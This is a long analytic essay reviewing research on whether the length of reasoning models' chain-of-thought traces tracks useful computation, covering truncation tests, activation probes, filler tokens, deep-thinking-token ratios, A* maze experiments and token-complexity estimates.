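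A model could track the cups using fewer tokens. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so the model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take only ten such rounds, which might fit into the layers of a single pass. A problem that looks like a long chain of steps may therefore need a short trace or none.

The theorems also treat trace length as a function of input length alone, so they bear on how traces should lengthen as problems get bigger, but not on why one of two equally long problems should get the longer trace. For a single trace, they establish only that a chain of dependent steps can't be longer than the trace's passes and their layers allow. A model may use much less of that capacity, or none.

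### Useful tokens and padding

A token count doesn't show how much of a trace contributed to the answer. To estimate that share, researchers have to alter the trace or look inside the model.

The most direct way to measure how much of a trace is useful is to cut it short and force an answer. Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* simulates this test under two extreme assumptions, for problems that a model solves when it finishes its trace. In one simulation, the whole trace is useful, and the model settles on its answer 80% of the way through on average. In the other, padding 0.2 to 2 times as long as the useful part follows it, so the model could answer correctly somewhere between a third and five sixths of the way through. With Wang's distributions, cutting the trace at the halfway point would leave about 2% of the answers correct in the first simulation and 58% in the second.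 Cutting it at 80% would leave 44% and nearly 100% correct, respectively.

Wang chose the distributions for illustration and did not fit them to data, but the difference in shape should hold for other choices. Accuracy that rises early and then stays flat suggests padding, while accuracy that stays low until near the end suggests useful work. The simulation also assumes that all padding comes at the end. A digression in the middle of a trace would look like useful work, because accuracy would keep rising after it.

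### Cutting traces at every tenth

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, 2026) ran such a test on five open models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion. The models wrote full traces for GPQA Diamond and for 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length and, like Carlon and colleagues, recorded the model's most probable answer letter at each cut.

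With no trace (the cut at zero), the models answered 30.8% to 42.3% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On MMLU-Pro they answered 40.4% to 50.4% correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten. With the full trace, they reached 49.0% to 73.1% on GPQA and 61.1% to 79.4% on MMLU-Pro. So on MMLU-Pro, the models achieved much of their margin over guessing without a trace.

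How far a model gets without a trace also depends on whether the work can run in parallel. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), Qwen3.5-397B was shown ten example questions with answers and then had to answer immediately. It got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. This fits the theory, because a model can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, whereas each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. But a large model has easily enough layers for seven sequential steps, so the failure must come from what the model has learned to do in one pass rather than from the theoretical limit.

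In tests by Ballon and colleagues, accuracy rose with nearly every additional tenth of the trace, and most steeply between 60% and 100%. This looks more like Wang's useful trace than the padded one, but two features of the test could exaggerate the late rise. A trace often states its answer near the end, so the last tenths may only report an answer the model has already computed. And a model cut off in the middle of a calculation may do worse than if it had aimed for a short trace from the start.

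Some of the later tokens made answers worse. Between the first cut and the last, 7% to 11% of GPQA answers and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro answers went from right to wrong. Qwen3-8B lost accuracy in the final tenth because in 27% of its traces it wrote a box for the answer, which made the letter A more likely as the next token, whatever the question. The equation L = U + padding doesn't account for these harmful tokens.

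Ballon and colleagues measured the harm more directly by giving one model another's unfinished trace. They chose cases where the first model would have answered wrongly at that point, and forced the second, usually stronger, model to answer immediately. On GPQA, the second model repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% to 50.7% of cases after reading a fifth of the trace, and in 50.2% to 66.1% after reading four fifths. Letting it continue the trace helped, but less when it had read more. It then reached the right answer in 42.9% to 68.1% of cases after reading a fifth, and in 25.5% to 50.3% after reading four fifths.

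### Finding the answer before the trace ends

A model's activations may contain its answer long before the text does. If so, the late rise in accuracy would partly reflect when the model writes the answer down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested this on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on gpt-oss-120b, using MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) and GPQA Diamond.

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from an unfinished trace. A trained probe predicted the answer letter from a weighted average of the activations so far. Forced answering, as in the tests by Ballon and colleagues, cut the trace off and asked the model for a letter. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and either named the answer the trace had reached or declined to name one. If the probe can predict the answer much earlier than the monitor,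 the text lags behind the model's internal state, and Boppana and colleagues call it performative.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the harder questions.

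In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU questions, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish, so the text after the start looks like padding. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change.

Another of their examples shows that a stable answer can still be wrong. The question was what a print statement would output in Python 3, and the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping at 90% confidence would have kept the mistake. Checks that don't change the answer are padding in hindsight, but a model that never checks will miss errors that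 checking would have caught.

Boppana and colleagues measured this trade-off by ending R1's traces once the probe's confidence passed a threshold. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and an 80% threshold on GPQA Diamond saved 50%, both while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Their headline figures are savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy, so the measured amount of padding depends partly on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

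How much of a trace is useful also depends on the model. In the smallest distilled version of R1 (1.5 billion parameters), the probe's accuracy started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need intermediate computation to answer a question that the large model answers from memory.

The probe learned to predict which letter the model would choose, but a model does not always use the information a probe can extract from it. Both test sets are also multiple-choice, so a model may favour one of the four letters without having worked anything out. This would be less of a problem with open questions that have numerical answers.

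### Padding inside a trace

Cutting and probing can detect padding that comes after the answer is settled. To find padding earlier in a trace, one can train the model to omit it and check whether accuracy falls. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. They compared the log-probability the model had assigned to each token with the average for the response, and treated stretches of tokens with unusually high probability as the core of the trace. One version of their training then penalized the other tokens whenever a response exceeded a length limit.

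In one closely examined trace, the word "wait" appeared four times. The two early uses had above-average log-probability, and one of them led the model to discover that it had misread the question. The two late uses had very low log-probability, and after the last one the model reopened a step it had already confirmed, using 700 more tokens.

On four sets of mathematics problems, the training cut the average response of Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same method cut the average from 4,741 tokens to 1,698, but accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1%, so some of the removed tokens had been useful.

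The result for the larger model suggests that much of its original length was padding, but the 76% figure doesn't measure how much. Zeng and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on AIME 2025, so it must have hit the cap on many problems. That would have lowered its accuracy and hidden its full length. The training also changed the model, which may now do more work per token.

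### Replacing the content

If a trace helps by storing intermediate results, replacing its content should remove the benefit. Ballon and colleagues tried three replacements, each the same length as the original: the model's own tokens in random order, random tokens, and a piece of the trace for a different question. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to no trace, as a range over the five models and two benchmarks.

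| What filled the trace | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Extra length alone barely helped these models. Shuffling a trace's tokens preserved some of the benefit, probably because the trace still contained relevant terms and often the answer. But most of the gain came from coherent text about the question being answered.

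This appears to contradict the finding by Kambhampati's group that irrelevant training traces work about as well as sound ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, the group trained transformers on traces of A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and used a program to check every step and the final solution. Models trained on traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but even those trained on correct traces wrote invalid steps on the way to correct solutions.

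The difference probably comes from training. The models in *Beyond Semantics* saw corrupted traces from the start, so they could learn whatever use such tokens have. The models Ballon and colleagues tested had learned to use their own traces, and were then given text that didn't fit the question. Irrelevant text can be harmless in training traces and still mislead a model that already relies on its trace.

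### Tokens with no content at all

Filler tokens make it easier to separate a trace's computation from its content. A filler sequence, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, is the same for every question, so its text contains no intermediate results. But the model still runs a forward pass at each filler position, and later positions can use what was computed there through attention.

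Filler tokens add only parallel computation. Because they don't depend on the model's output, the model can process the whole sequence at once, and the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. Processing 300 filler tokens takes about as many operations as writing a 300-token trace, but only writing the tokens one by one allows a longer chain.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small transformers could learn to do as well with filler tokens as with step-by-step traces on tasks that split into parallel parts. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler. When the training text mixed filler with traces whose steps depended on earlier results, filler gave no gain on problems of length 12 or 14. One model did well at length 10, but it still reached 93.0% with a tenth of the filler, so it hardly relied on filler.

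Newer models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes earlier work by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. In the paper's own tests on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi models, the gain grew with the number of filler tokens, levelled off and then declined at very long lengths. Filler helped only when placed between the question and the answer, as expected if the model uses those positions to work on the question.

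Baherwani and colleagues ran a wider test of 17 kinds of filler on 13 frontier models, using 1,000 problems from each of three tasks: four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. Many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but some did not. The effects also varied erratically with the task and the prompt. Qwen3-235B gained from every kind of filler when counting variables, from none in nested arithmetic, and from only some in multiplication. In multiplication, the kinds that hurt it most when the prompt had no examples helped it most when the prompt had ten.

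Some of these effects may have little to do with extra computation. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. In one setting, Qwen3-235B kept its gain on multiplication even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from using information from the question, so the model cannot have been working on the question at those positions. They therefore do not attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

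Smaller models show similarly mixed results. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains from filler of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions. The smaller models gained from almost any kind of filler, and the more capable ones gained less. Adding more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally uses to fill out short inputs, sharply reduced most models' accuracy.

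On tasks where filler works, a model can do useful computation at positions where the text is meaningless, so nobody can identify padding just by crossing out what looks irrelevant in a trace. But filler falls well short of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which Baherwani and colleagues say it cannot match. In a long useful trace, the model does sequential computation that it does not do over a row of dots, and that computation depends on the content of the tokens.

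### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of effort based on how the model computes each token. A model builds its prediction of the next token over successive layers. Its final step converts activations into token probabilities, and applying that step to an earlier layer's activations shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Chen and colleagues count a token as deep-thinking if this prediction settles only in the last layers. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.

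More exactly, let q be the prediction after the last layer and pₗ the prediction after layer l. The distance between the two is

D = H((q + pₗ)/2) − ½H(q) − ½H(pₗ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is zero if the two predictions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D falls to 0.5 or less, and it counts as deep-thinking if that layer lies at or beyond 85% of the model's depth. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. Common words such as "and" often settled early, while the numbers after an equals sign settled late. In one response, the answer "13" settled in earlier and earlier layers after its first appearance, so repeating a finished answer should lower the ratio.

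Chen and colleagues tested the measure on eight model variants, six of them gpt-oss models at different effort settings, and on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. They sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five equal groups by their ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and question set and was negative in two of them. The same procedure for token count gave an average of −0.594, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

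These numbers are weaker evidence against length than they seem. A negative correlation predicts as well as a positive one of the same size, so the sizes to compare are 0.687 and 0.594. In 12 of the 32 combinations, shortness correlated with accuracy more strongly than the deep-thinking ratio did. Correlations over five group averages are also much higher than correlations over individual responses, because averaging removes most of the scatter. The groups also pool responses to different questions, so the correlation may be high only because easy questions produce high ratios.

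A correlation with accuracy also does not show that the ratio measures effort. People put more effort into hard problems and still get more of them wrong, so accuracy can fall as effort rises. The ratio behaves more like a sign that a response is going well. It also does not give the total number of deep-thinking tokens, because it is a proportion. A response of 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.3 contains fewer of them than one of 10,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.1. The model runs every layer for every token, so a token that settles early takes as much computation as one that settles late.

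The definition depends on choices that are hard to justify independently. In a test with gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, lowering the threshold for D from 0.5 to 0.25 flattened the relationship with accuracy. A prediction may also appear to settle late because the middle layers hold the answer in a form that the final conversion step can't decode. Computing the ratio requires access to activations, so only the developers of a closed model can compute it for that model.

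The ratio does help in choosing between responses. From 48 responses per question, Chen and colleagues kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. This matched or beat a vote over all 48 on all four question sets and used about half the tokens. The first 50 tokens of each response were enough to rank them. On AIME 2025, with gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, ranking by those 50 tokens gave 94.7% accuracy and ranking by the whole response gave 94.0%, although responses averaged about 6,400 tokens. If the first hundredth of a response works as well for ranking as the whole, the ratio probably reflects how the response began more than how much work the model did in it.

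## Problems whose work can be counted

For some problems, the work needed to reach a solution can be counted exactly. A search program can log every step it takes through a maze, for example, and researchers can compare the length of that log with the length of a model's trace. However, the model may solve the problem in a different way.

### Searching a maze with A\*

A\* (pronounced "A star") finds a shortest route between two cells of a grid. Some cells are walls, and each move goes one cell up, down, left or right. For every cell n that it reaches, the algorithm computes

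f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the moves still needed. On a grid the usual estimate is the Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and ignores the walls.

The algorithm keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet examined. At each step it takes the cell with the smallest f off the list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. If a neighbour is already on the list, the algorithm lowers its g only when the new route is shorter. The search ends when the algorithm closes the goal. Because the Manhattan distance never overestimates the remaining moves, the algorithm finds a shortest route.

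*Beyond A\** (2024) trained transformers to write out such a search before giving the route, and even the smallest beat much larger models that wrote only the route. The written search is a log with one entry per operation. The entry "create 17 11 c1 c3" records that A\* added cell (17, 11) to the open list, one move from the start and an estimated three from the goal. A "close" entry records that A\* examined a cell.

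### A model trained on maze searches

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used these logs to test whether a longer trace means a harder problem. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30 by 30 grid with Wilson's algorithm, which carves passages by random walks and erases every loop, so exactly one route joins any two open cells. They ran A\* on each maze and stored its log and the route. They then took the design of Qwen's 0.5-billion-parameter model and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained this model from random starting values for 255,000 steps of eight mazes each, about four passes through the data.

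This set-up removes the common uncertainties about training data and problem difficulty. The model was trained only on mazes, logs and routes, whereas nobody outside a company knows what a commercial model was trained on. The difficulty of each maze is the number of operations that A\* needs to solve it, which is proportional to the length of the log.

On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, the model gave a correct route 80% of the time. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles, where it only had to walk from the start to the goal, and it solved 5. Almost none of its traces matched the corresponding A\* log in length, even approximately. On some of the easiest grids, the model reached its 32,000-token limit without giving an answer.

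Palod and colleagues also tried 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. On Wilson mazes, trace length visibly rose with the length of the A\* log. The relationship disappeared on Searchformer-style mazes, which follow *Beyond A\** in covering a random 30% to 50% of the grid with walls. They conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem lies from the training data, not on how much computation it takes. They attribute the match on Wilson mazes to approximate recall. They also suggest that methods that shorten traces to make models more efficient may rest on a flawed premise.

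### What the correlations show

*Performative Thinking?* gives no correlation coefficients for its scatter plots and bases its argument on how few points lie near y = x. That test is stricter than correlation, because a model that wrote exactly twice as many tokens as A\* on every maze would have a perfect correlation and no points on the line. Commercial reasoning models add padding, so there is no reason to expect their trace lengths to equal an algorithm's, and only the correlation is informative for them.

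The same group's later paper, *Beyond Semantics*, gave Pearson coefficients, which measure how close the points come to a straight line, and Spearman coefficients, which measure how well the two rankings agree. The coefficients for the model trained on Wilson mazes were as follows.

| Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five generators together | 0.008 | 0.41 |

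On Wilson mazes the ranking is almost perfect, but the Pearson coefficient is only moderate. A few runaway traces could explain the gap. Suppose 1,000 logs have a mean length of 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the model's traces match them in length, except for six that run to 32,000 tokens. The Pearson coefficient is then about 0.4 and the Spearman about 0.99. The same effect can push the Pearson coefficient across all five generators to nearly zero, so the 0.41 is a fairer summary of that row.

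The zero correlation on Searchformer-style mazes is hard to interpret because the model solved none of them, so the length of its traces cannot show how many tokens a successful solution takes. To separate trace length from difficulty convincingly, an experiment would need unfamiliar mazes that the model can still solve. The tests included such mazes, since the model solved 83% of those from Kruskal's algorithm, another generator that leaves no loops, but neither paper gives a separate correlation for them.

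### How much work an open grid takes

Palod and colleagues call the obstacle-free grids trivial, and for a person they are. For A\*, the difficulty depends on how the program breaks ties. If the start and goal are opposite corners of an open m by m grid, every cell lies on some shortest route and so has the same f, 2m − 2. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines how many cells A\* expands before it reaches the goal.

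If the program breaks ties by choosing the cell furthest from the start, it goes straight to the goal and closes only the 2m − 1 cells on one route. If it chooses the cell it found earliest, it closes cells in order of their distance from the start, so it closes all m² cells, ending with the goal. On a 3 by 3 grid the two rules close 5 and 9 cells, and on a 30 by 30 grid they close 59 and 900. Both programs are A\* with the Manhattan distance, and they return routes of the same length.

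The one search that Palod and colleagues print in full follows the rule that takes more operations. It runs from (18, 11) to (15, 12), a distance of four moves. A\* closes all eight cells in the rectangle between those two cells, in the order it found them, and the search takes 25 operations, including creations. A program that preferred the furthest cell would have closed five cells and needed 18 operations.

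Each entry in a correct log seems to take five tokens, one for the word and one for each of the four numbers. The open grids had four layers of wall around the edge, which left an open area of 22 by 22 cells. A search from corner to corner closes 484 cells and creates 483, for a total of 967 operations, or about 4,800 tokens. A Wilson maze on this grid has only 449 open cells, so a search of it can take at most 897 operations, or about 4,500 tokens. The hardest open grid therefore requires slightly more A\* operations than any maze in the training data.

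Most open grids were much easier than that, because Palod and colleagues chose the start and the goal at random. The average search would take about 165 operations, or roughly 800 tokens, so most of the grids were easy for A\* as well. The tie-breaking rule doesn't distort the plots either, since the horizontal axis shows the log that the group's own program produced, ties included. A trace of 32,000 tokens is more than six times as long as the longest correct log under either rule. The objection weakens the claim that these are the simplest possible problems, but the model's traces were still far too long.

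The example also shows that the number of A\* operations is only loosely related to the work a model must do. On an empty grid, a person can just subtract the coordinates. A pretrained model can also do without the search. *Beyond Semantics* describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes to write the route without a search log before it, and it solved 99.7% of new mazes. The model may have seen mazes before this training, and the route itself is a long text that can hold intermediate results. Still, the minimum sufficient trace length for that model on these mazes is close to zero, however many operations A\* needs.

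### Distance from the training data

The two papers do not provide enough support for explaining trace length by distance. Neither measures distance numerically. Both group mazes by generator and treat every maze from outside the training generator as further away, so readers cannot check whether trace length increases with distance.

Some of the results fit badly with distance from the training data as the only cause. The Wilson test mazes all come from the same source as the training mazes, so their distance should vary little, yet ranking them by trace length gives almost the same order as ranking them by work. In another experiment, *Beyond Semantics* trained a model on Wilson mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range and 72.8% of mazes with shorter logs, but only 35.0% as the logs grew to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% as they grew to 4,500.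 Both the shorter and the longer logs were outside the training range, but accuracy fell only for the longer ones.

Accuracy on the five generators suggests a more specific explanation than distance. The table shows the share of mazes solved by a model trained on Wilson mazes and by one trained on Searchformer-style mazes.

| Test mazes | Loops possible? | Wilson-trained model | Searchformer-trained model |
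|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | No | 79.9% | 40.8% |
| Kruskal | No | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Depth-first search | No | 54.0% | 19.9% |
| Drunkard's walk | Yes | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Yes | 0.0% | 56.2% |

The Wilson-trained model failed completely wherever the maze could contain loops. In a maze without loops, whenever A\* closes a cell, the only neighbour it has already reached is the one it came from. A model can therefore write perfect logs by creating every free neighbour except that one, without learning to check whether a cell is already on a list. On an open grid, this shortcut lists a cell again for every route that reaches it. If the start and the goal are opposite corners of a 7 by 7 rectangle, the correct log has 123 operations, or about 600 tokens. The shortcut would need about 10,000 operations, or 50,000 tokens, well past the limit.

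If this is what happened, the model ran on because it had never learned one rule of the algorithm, and an equally unfamiliar maze without loops would get a trace of normal length. Neither paper tests this idea, and it can't be the full explanation, because the shortcut would still finish on small rectangles, yet the model solved only 5 of 100 open grids. The error counts in *Beyond Semantics* don't settle the question either. The first error was an attempt to close a cell twice in only 0.04% of the Wilson-trained model's traces, but the checker set aside 36% of the traces as malformed without examining them further, and these probably include the traces that broke off at the limit.

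A second objection is that the model learned its trace lengths by imitation, not by finding through trial and error that some mazes reward a longer trace. It was trained on logs whose length equaled the work by construction, and it learned to stop where they did, once the goal was closed. If it never closes the goal, it has no learned point at which to stop. Outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a model when to stop in a different way, so neither the strong correlation on Wilson mazes nor the lack of one elsewhere carries over directly to models such as R1. *Beyond Semantics* also applied GRPO to the Wilson-trained model, raising its accuracy on Wilson mazes from 79.9% to 89.6%, but the paper reports no trace lengths after that training. On logic puzzles, *ZebraLogic* (2025) found that the hidden traces of OpenAI's o1 models did lengthen as the number of possible arrangements grew.

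The best evidence against tying trace length to computational work comes from the models that *Beyond Semantics* trained on irrelevant traces. For one of them, the group shuffled the logs among the same Wilson mazes, so a log's length was unrelated to its maze. That model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the one trained on the correct logs, and 99.5% after GRPO. A model trained on routes alone, from the same random start, solved only 10.0%. The paper gives no trace lengths for the shuffled model, but the model's first round of training could not have taught it to write longer traces for harder mazes. Training on traces helped this small model a great deal, whether or not their lengths matched the work.

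### Steps and states

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied pretrained models on tasks closer to ordinary use. They describe each problem as a finite automaton, the kind of machine in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, and compare two kinds of complexity, the number of steps N and the number of states k, which can vary separately. To decide whether the string 00110 contains an even number of ones, an automaton needs two states (even and odd) and takes five steps, one per digit. The table shows what N and k mean in four of the ten tasks.

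| Task | Steps (N) | States (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects that people swap | Number of swaps | Number of objects |
| Tracking a position in a circular list | Number of moves | Number of possible positions |
| Evaluating a nested true-or-false expression | Depth of nesting | Number of distinct operators |
| Working out who is lying | Number of people | Number of people |

Lee, Rush and Vafa tested 15 models, including six reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They didn't tell the models how long their responses should be. They sorted the responses to each kind of problem by length and looked for the length at which accuracy peaked, which they call the critical length. They then varied N and k and measured how the critical length changed.

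Trace length rose with the number of steps, with a correlation that averaged about 0.8 and was at least 0.6 for every model. Its average correlation with the number of states was 0.23. This is roughly what Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would suggest, since it uses one token per step however many states the automaton has. Writing down which of fifty objects someone holds takes about as many tokens as writing down which of five.

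The average for states shows hardly any effect, but results for individual models range from −0.88 for a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model to 0.84 for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tasks also define states very differently, and in the lying task the two measures are equal. Problems with more steps usually have longer questions, so a model that restates each line of the question will write more for that reason alone.

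The critical length is also not the minimum sufficient length. Most of the models ran without random sampling, so each gave one response per problem, and the lengths being compared come from different problems with the same N and k. A problem that is harder than N and k indicate may get a response that is both longer and wrong. Accuracy would then fall at long lengths even if the extra tokens did no harm.

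A linear formula with N and k as inputs predicted the critical length for new problems, accounting for about 65% of the variation on average. Keeping only the responses close to the predicted length improved accuracy by 0 to 3.8 points, depending on the model, including 1.2 points for o3-mini and 2.7 for R1.

These results conflict less with the maze experiment than they first seem to. Palod and colleagues measured how long a model's traces were, including on problems it could not solve. Lee, Rush and Vafa measured the trace length at which a model does best, and left out models that did little better than guessing on a task. Trace length can follow the number of steps on problems a model handles and stop doing so on problems it fails.

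### Does length grow in proportion?

A correlation shows that length rises with work but not how fast. Kaiser and colleagues, whose puzzles come with a count of the work W in each one, propose a measure for this. If T is the number of tokens a model writes, they compute

κ = mean(T) / (mean(W) × mean(T/W)).

If two puzzles take 10 and 100 units of work, a model that writes 20 tokens per unit uses 200 and 2,000 tokens, and κ is exactly 1. A model that writes 1,000 tokens for either puzzle has κ = 0.33. A model whose tokens grow with the square of the work, from 100 to 10,000, has κ = 1.67. A value near 1 therefore means that the number of tokens per unit of work stays about the same as puzzles get bigger, which one would want before using length to measure work.

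Models differed less in κ than in their average number of tokens per unit, but their rankings by κ varied with the kind of problem. Kaiser and colleagues ranked their 14 open models by κ on the four benchmarks that they had used to compare wordiness. The rankings on arithmetic, proofs and constraint puzzles were positively correlated with one another (0.41 to 0.81), but all three were negatively correlated with the ranking on CogniLoad (−0.35 to −0.23). A model whose traces grow steeply with the work on one kind of problem may therefore not do so on another, so a conversion rate from tokens to work would have to be fitted for each model on each kind of problem.

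### How fast the minimum must grow

Researchers can use theory to study the shortest possible trace, as opposed to the one a model writes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simplified picture of how a model produces one token. In this picture, wherever the text so far is split in two, the model can learn about the first part only from a summary of fixed size and the content of a fixed number of tokens that it looks up. Some problems need more information than this, so a model cannot solve them in a single token when the input is long.

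One such problem is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. The summary of the first half would have to convey the count, which can outgrow any summary of limited size. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that a trace for this problem must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. They constructed pairs of strings that have different answers but look identical to the model at every step of a shorter trace, so it must get one of them wrong. They proved the same for finding three numbers that sum to zero in clock arithmetic, and for deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, except that in the network problem the trace must grow with the number of links.

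The route problem is close to the maze problem, but the result describes the worst case as networks get larger, and the mazes of Palod and colleagues all share one grid size. It therefore doesn't imply that one maze on a 30 by 30 grid needs a longer trace than another. Some problems also need a much shorter trace than their input length suggests. Following a chain of pointers takes a trace as long as the chain, however much other text surrounds it. Parity, the even-or-odd example above, needs no trace under this analysis because a one-bit summary is enough.

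In tests on the three problems, GPT-5.2's token counts grew approximately in proportion to problem size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Both results fit the theory, which gives only a lower bound on the number of tokens needed. Accuracy fell sharply when Tomlinson and colleagues set too small a token budget. They add that models often use far more tokens than the lower bound requires, so it remains possible to cut token counts by a constant factor even where they cannot be made to grow more slowly with problem size.

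The lower bound applies to a simplified model, which has a loophole that Tomlinson and colleagues point out themselves. The simplified model doesn't limit how much computation goes into the summary, so a language model that first copies out its whole input can then solve any problem in one more token, even a problem that no computer can solve. They therefore define a stricter version for their estimates of how many tokens are enough. In that version, there is still a wide gap between the lower bound and the best known method for finding routes in a network. The lower bound grows with the number of links, while the number of tokens the method uses grows with the square of the number of points.

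### A minimum length for each question

Benchmark questions have no automaton and no obvious size, so any minimum length has to be estimated by experiment. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) estimated one for each question in three sets of 500 mathematics questions, using ordinary language models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried 31 instructions on each question to get responses of different lengths. Some asked the model to be concise, to stay within a given number of words, to drop proper grammar, to write only numbers or to answer in Chinese.

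Lee, Che and Peng hypothesize that, for a given model, every question i has a threshold τᵢ, its "token complexity", and that the model answers correctly exactly when its response has at least τᵢ tokens. This is a strong form of the minimum sufficient length, because it assumes that only the number of tokens matters. For one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every instruction that produced more than about 53 tokens, and wrong with those that produced fewer. For each question, they pick the τᵢ that best separates the right responses from the wrong ones among the 31. With these thresholds, length alone was enough to classify between 90% and 97% of responses correctly.

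That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each question gets its own threshold after the results are in. If 28 of 31 responses to a question are right, a threshold of zero classifies 90% of them correctly without using length. An infinite threshold works just as well for questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. These models solve most of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so many of its questions must be of this kind. A fairer test would report how much better the thresholds do than a guess that ignores length.

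The averages over questions are stronger evidence. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 42% when it gave only the answer in about 10 tokens, 79% when it reasoned in 189 tokens without proper grammar, and 81% when it worked step by step as usual in 586 tokens. The results for almost all the instructions fell on a single curve of accuracy against length, whatever the writing style. Lee, Che and Peng expect this to hold only for reasonably informative text, and think blank space would do worse.

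Token complexity depends on both the question and the model. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 97% and 95%, but the average threshold was 18 tokens for Sonnet and 42 for Haiku. Sonnet probably needed fewer tokens because it could do more of the work in each pass. So even a perfect estimate of the minimum token count would rank questions only by how demanding they are for one model. Tomlinson and colleagues say that their proofs help to confirm the token complexity hypothesis, but a proof that the minimum grows with problem size doesn't show that each question has a sharp threshold.

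Lee, Che and Peng compared GPT-4o's response lengths on the MMLU-Pro questions with the estimated thresholds, the minimum number of tokens each question needs. The rank correlation was 0.08 when the model gave only the answer, and between 0.28 and 0.57 for the other instructions they list. Across all models and question sets, it ranged from 0 to 0.6. When the model first guessed how many tokens a question needs and then tried to use that many, the correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.54 when it was told to ignore grammar. GPT-4o therefore adjusted its length to the question without being told to, but only roughly, and asking it to plan its length did not help.

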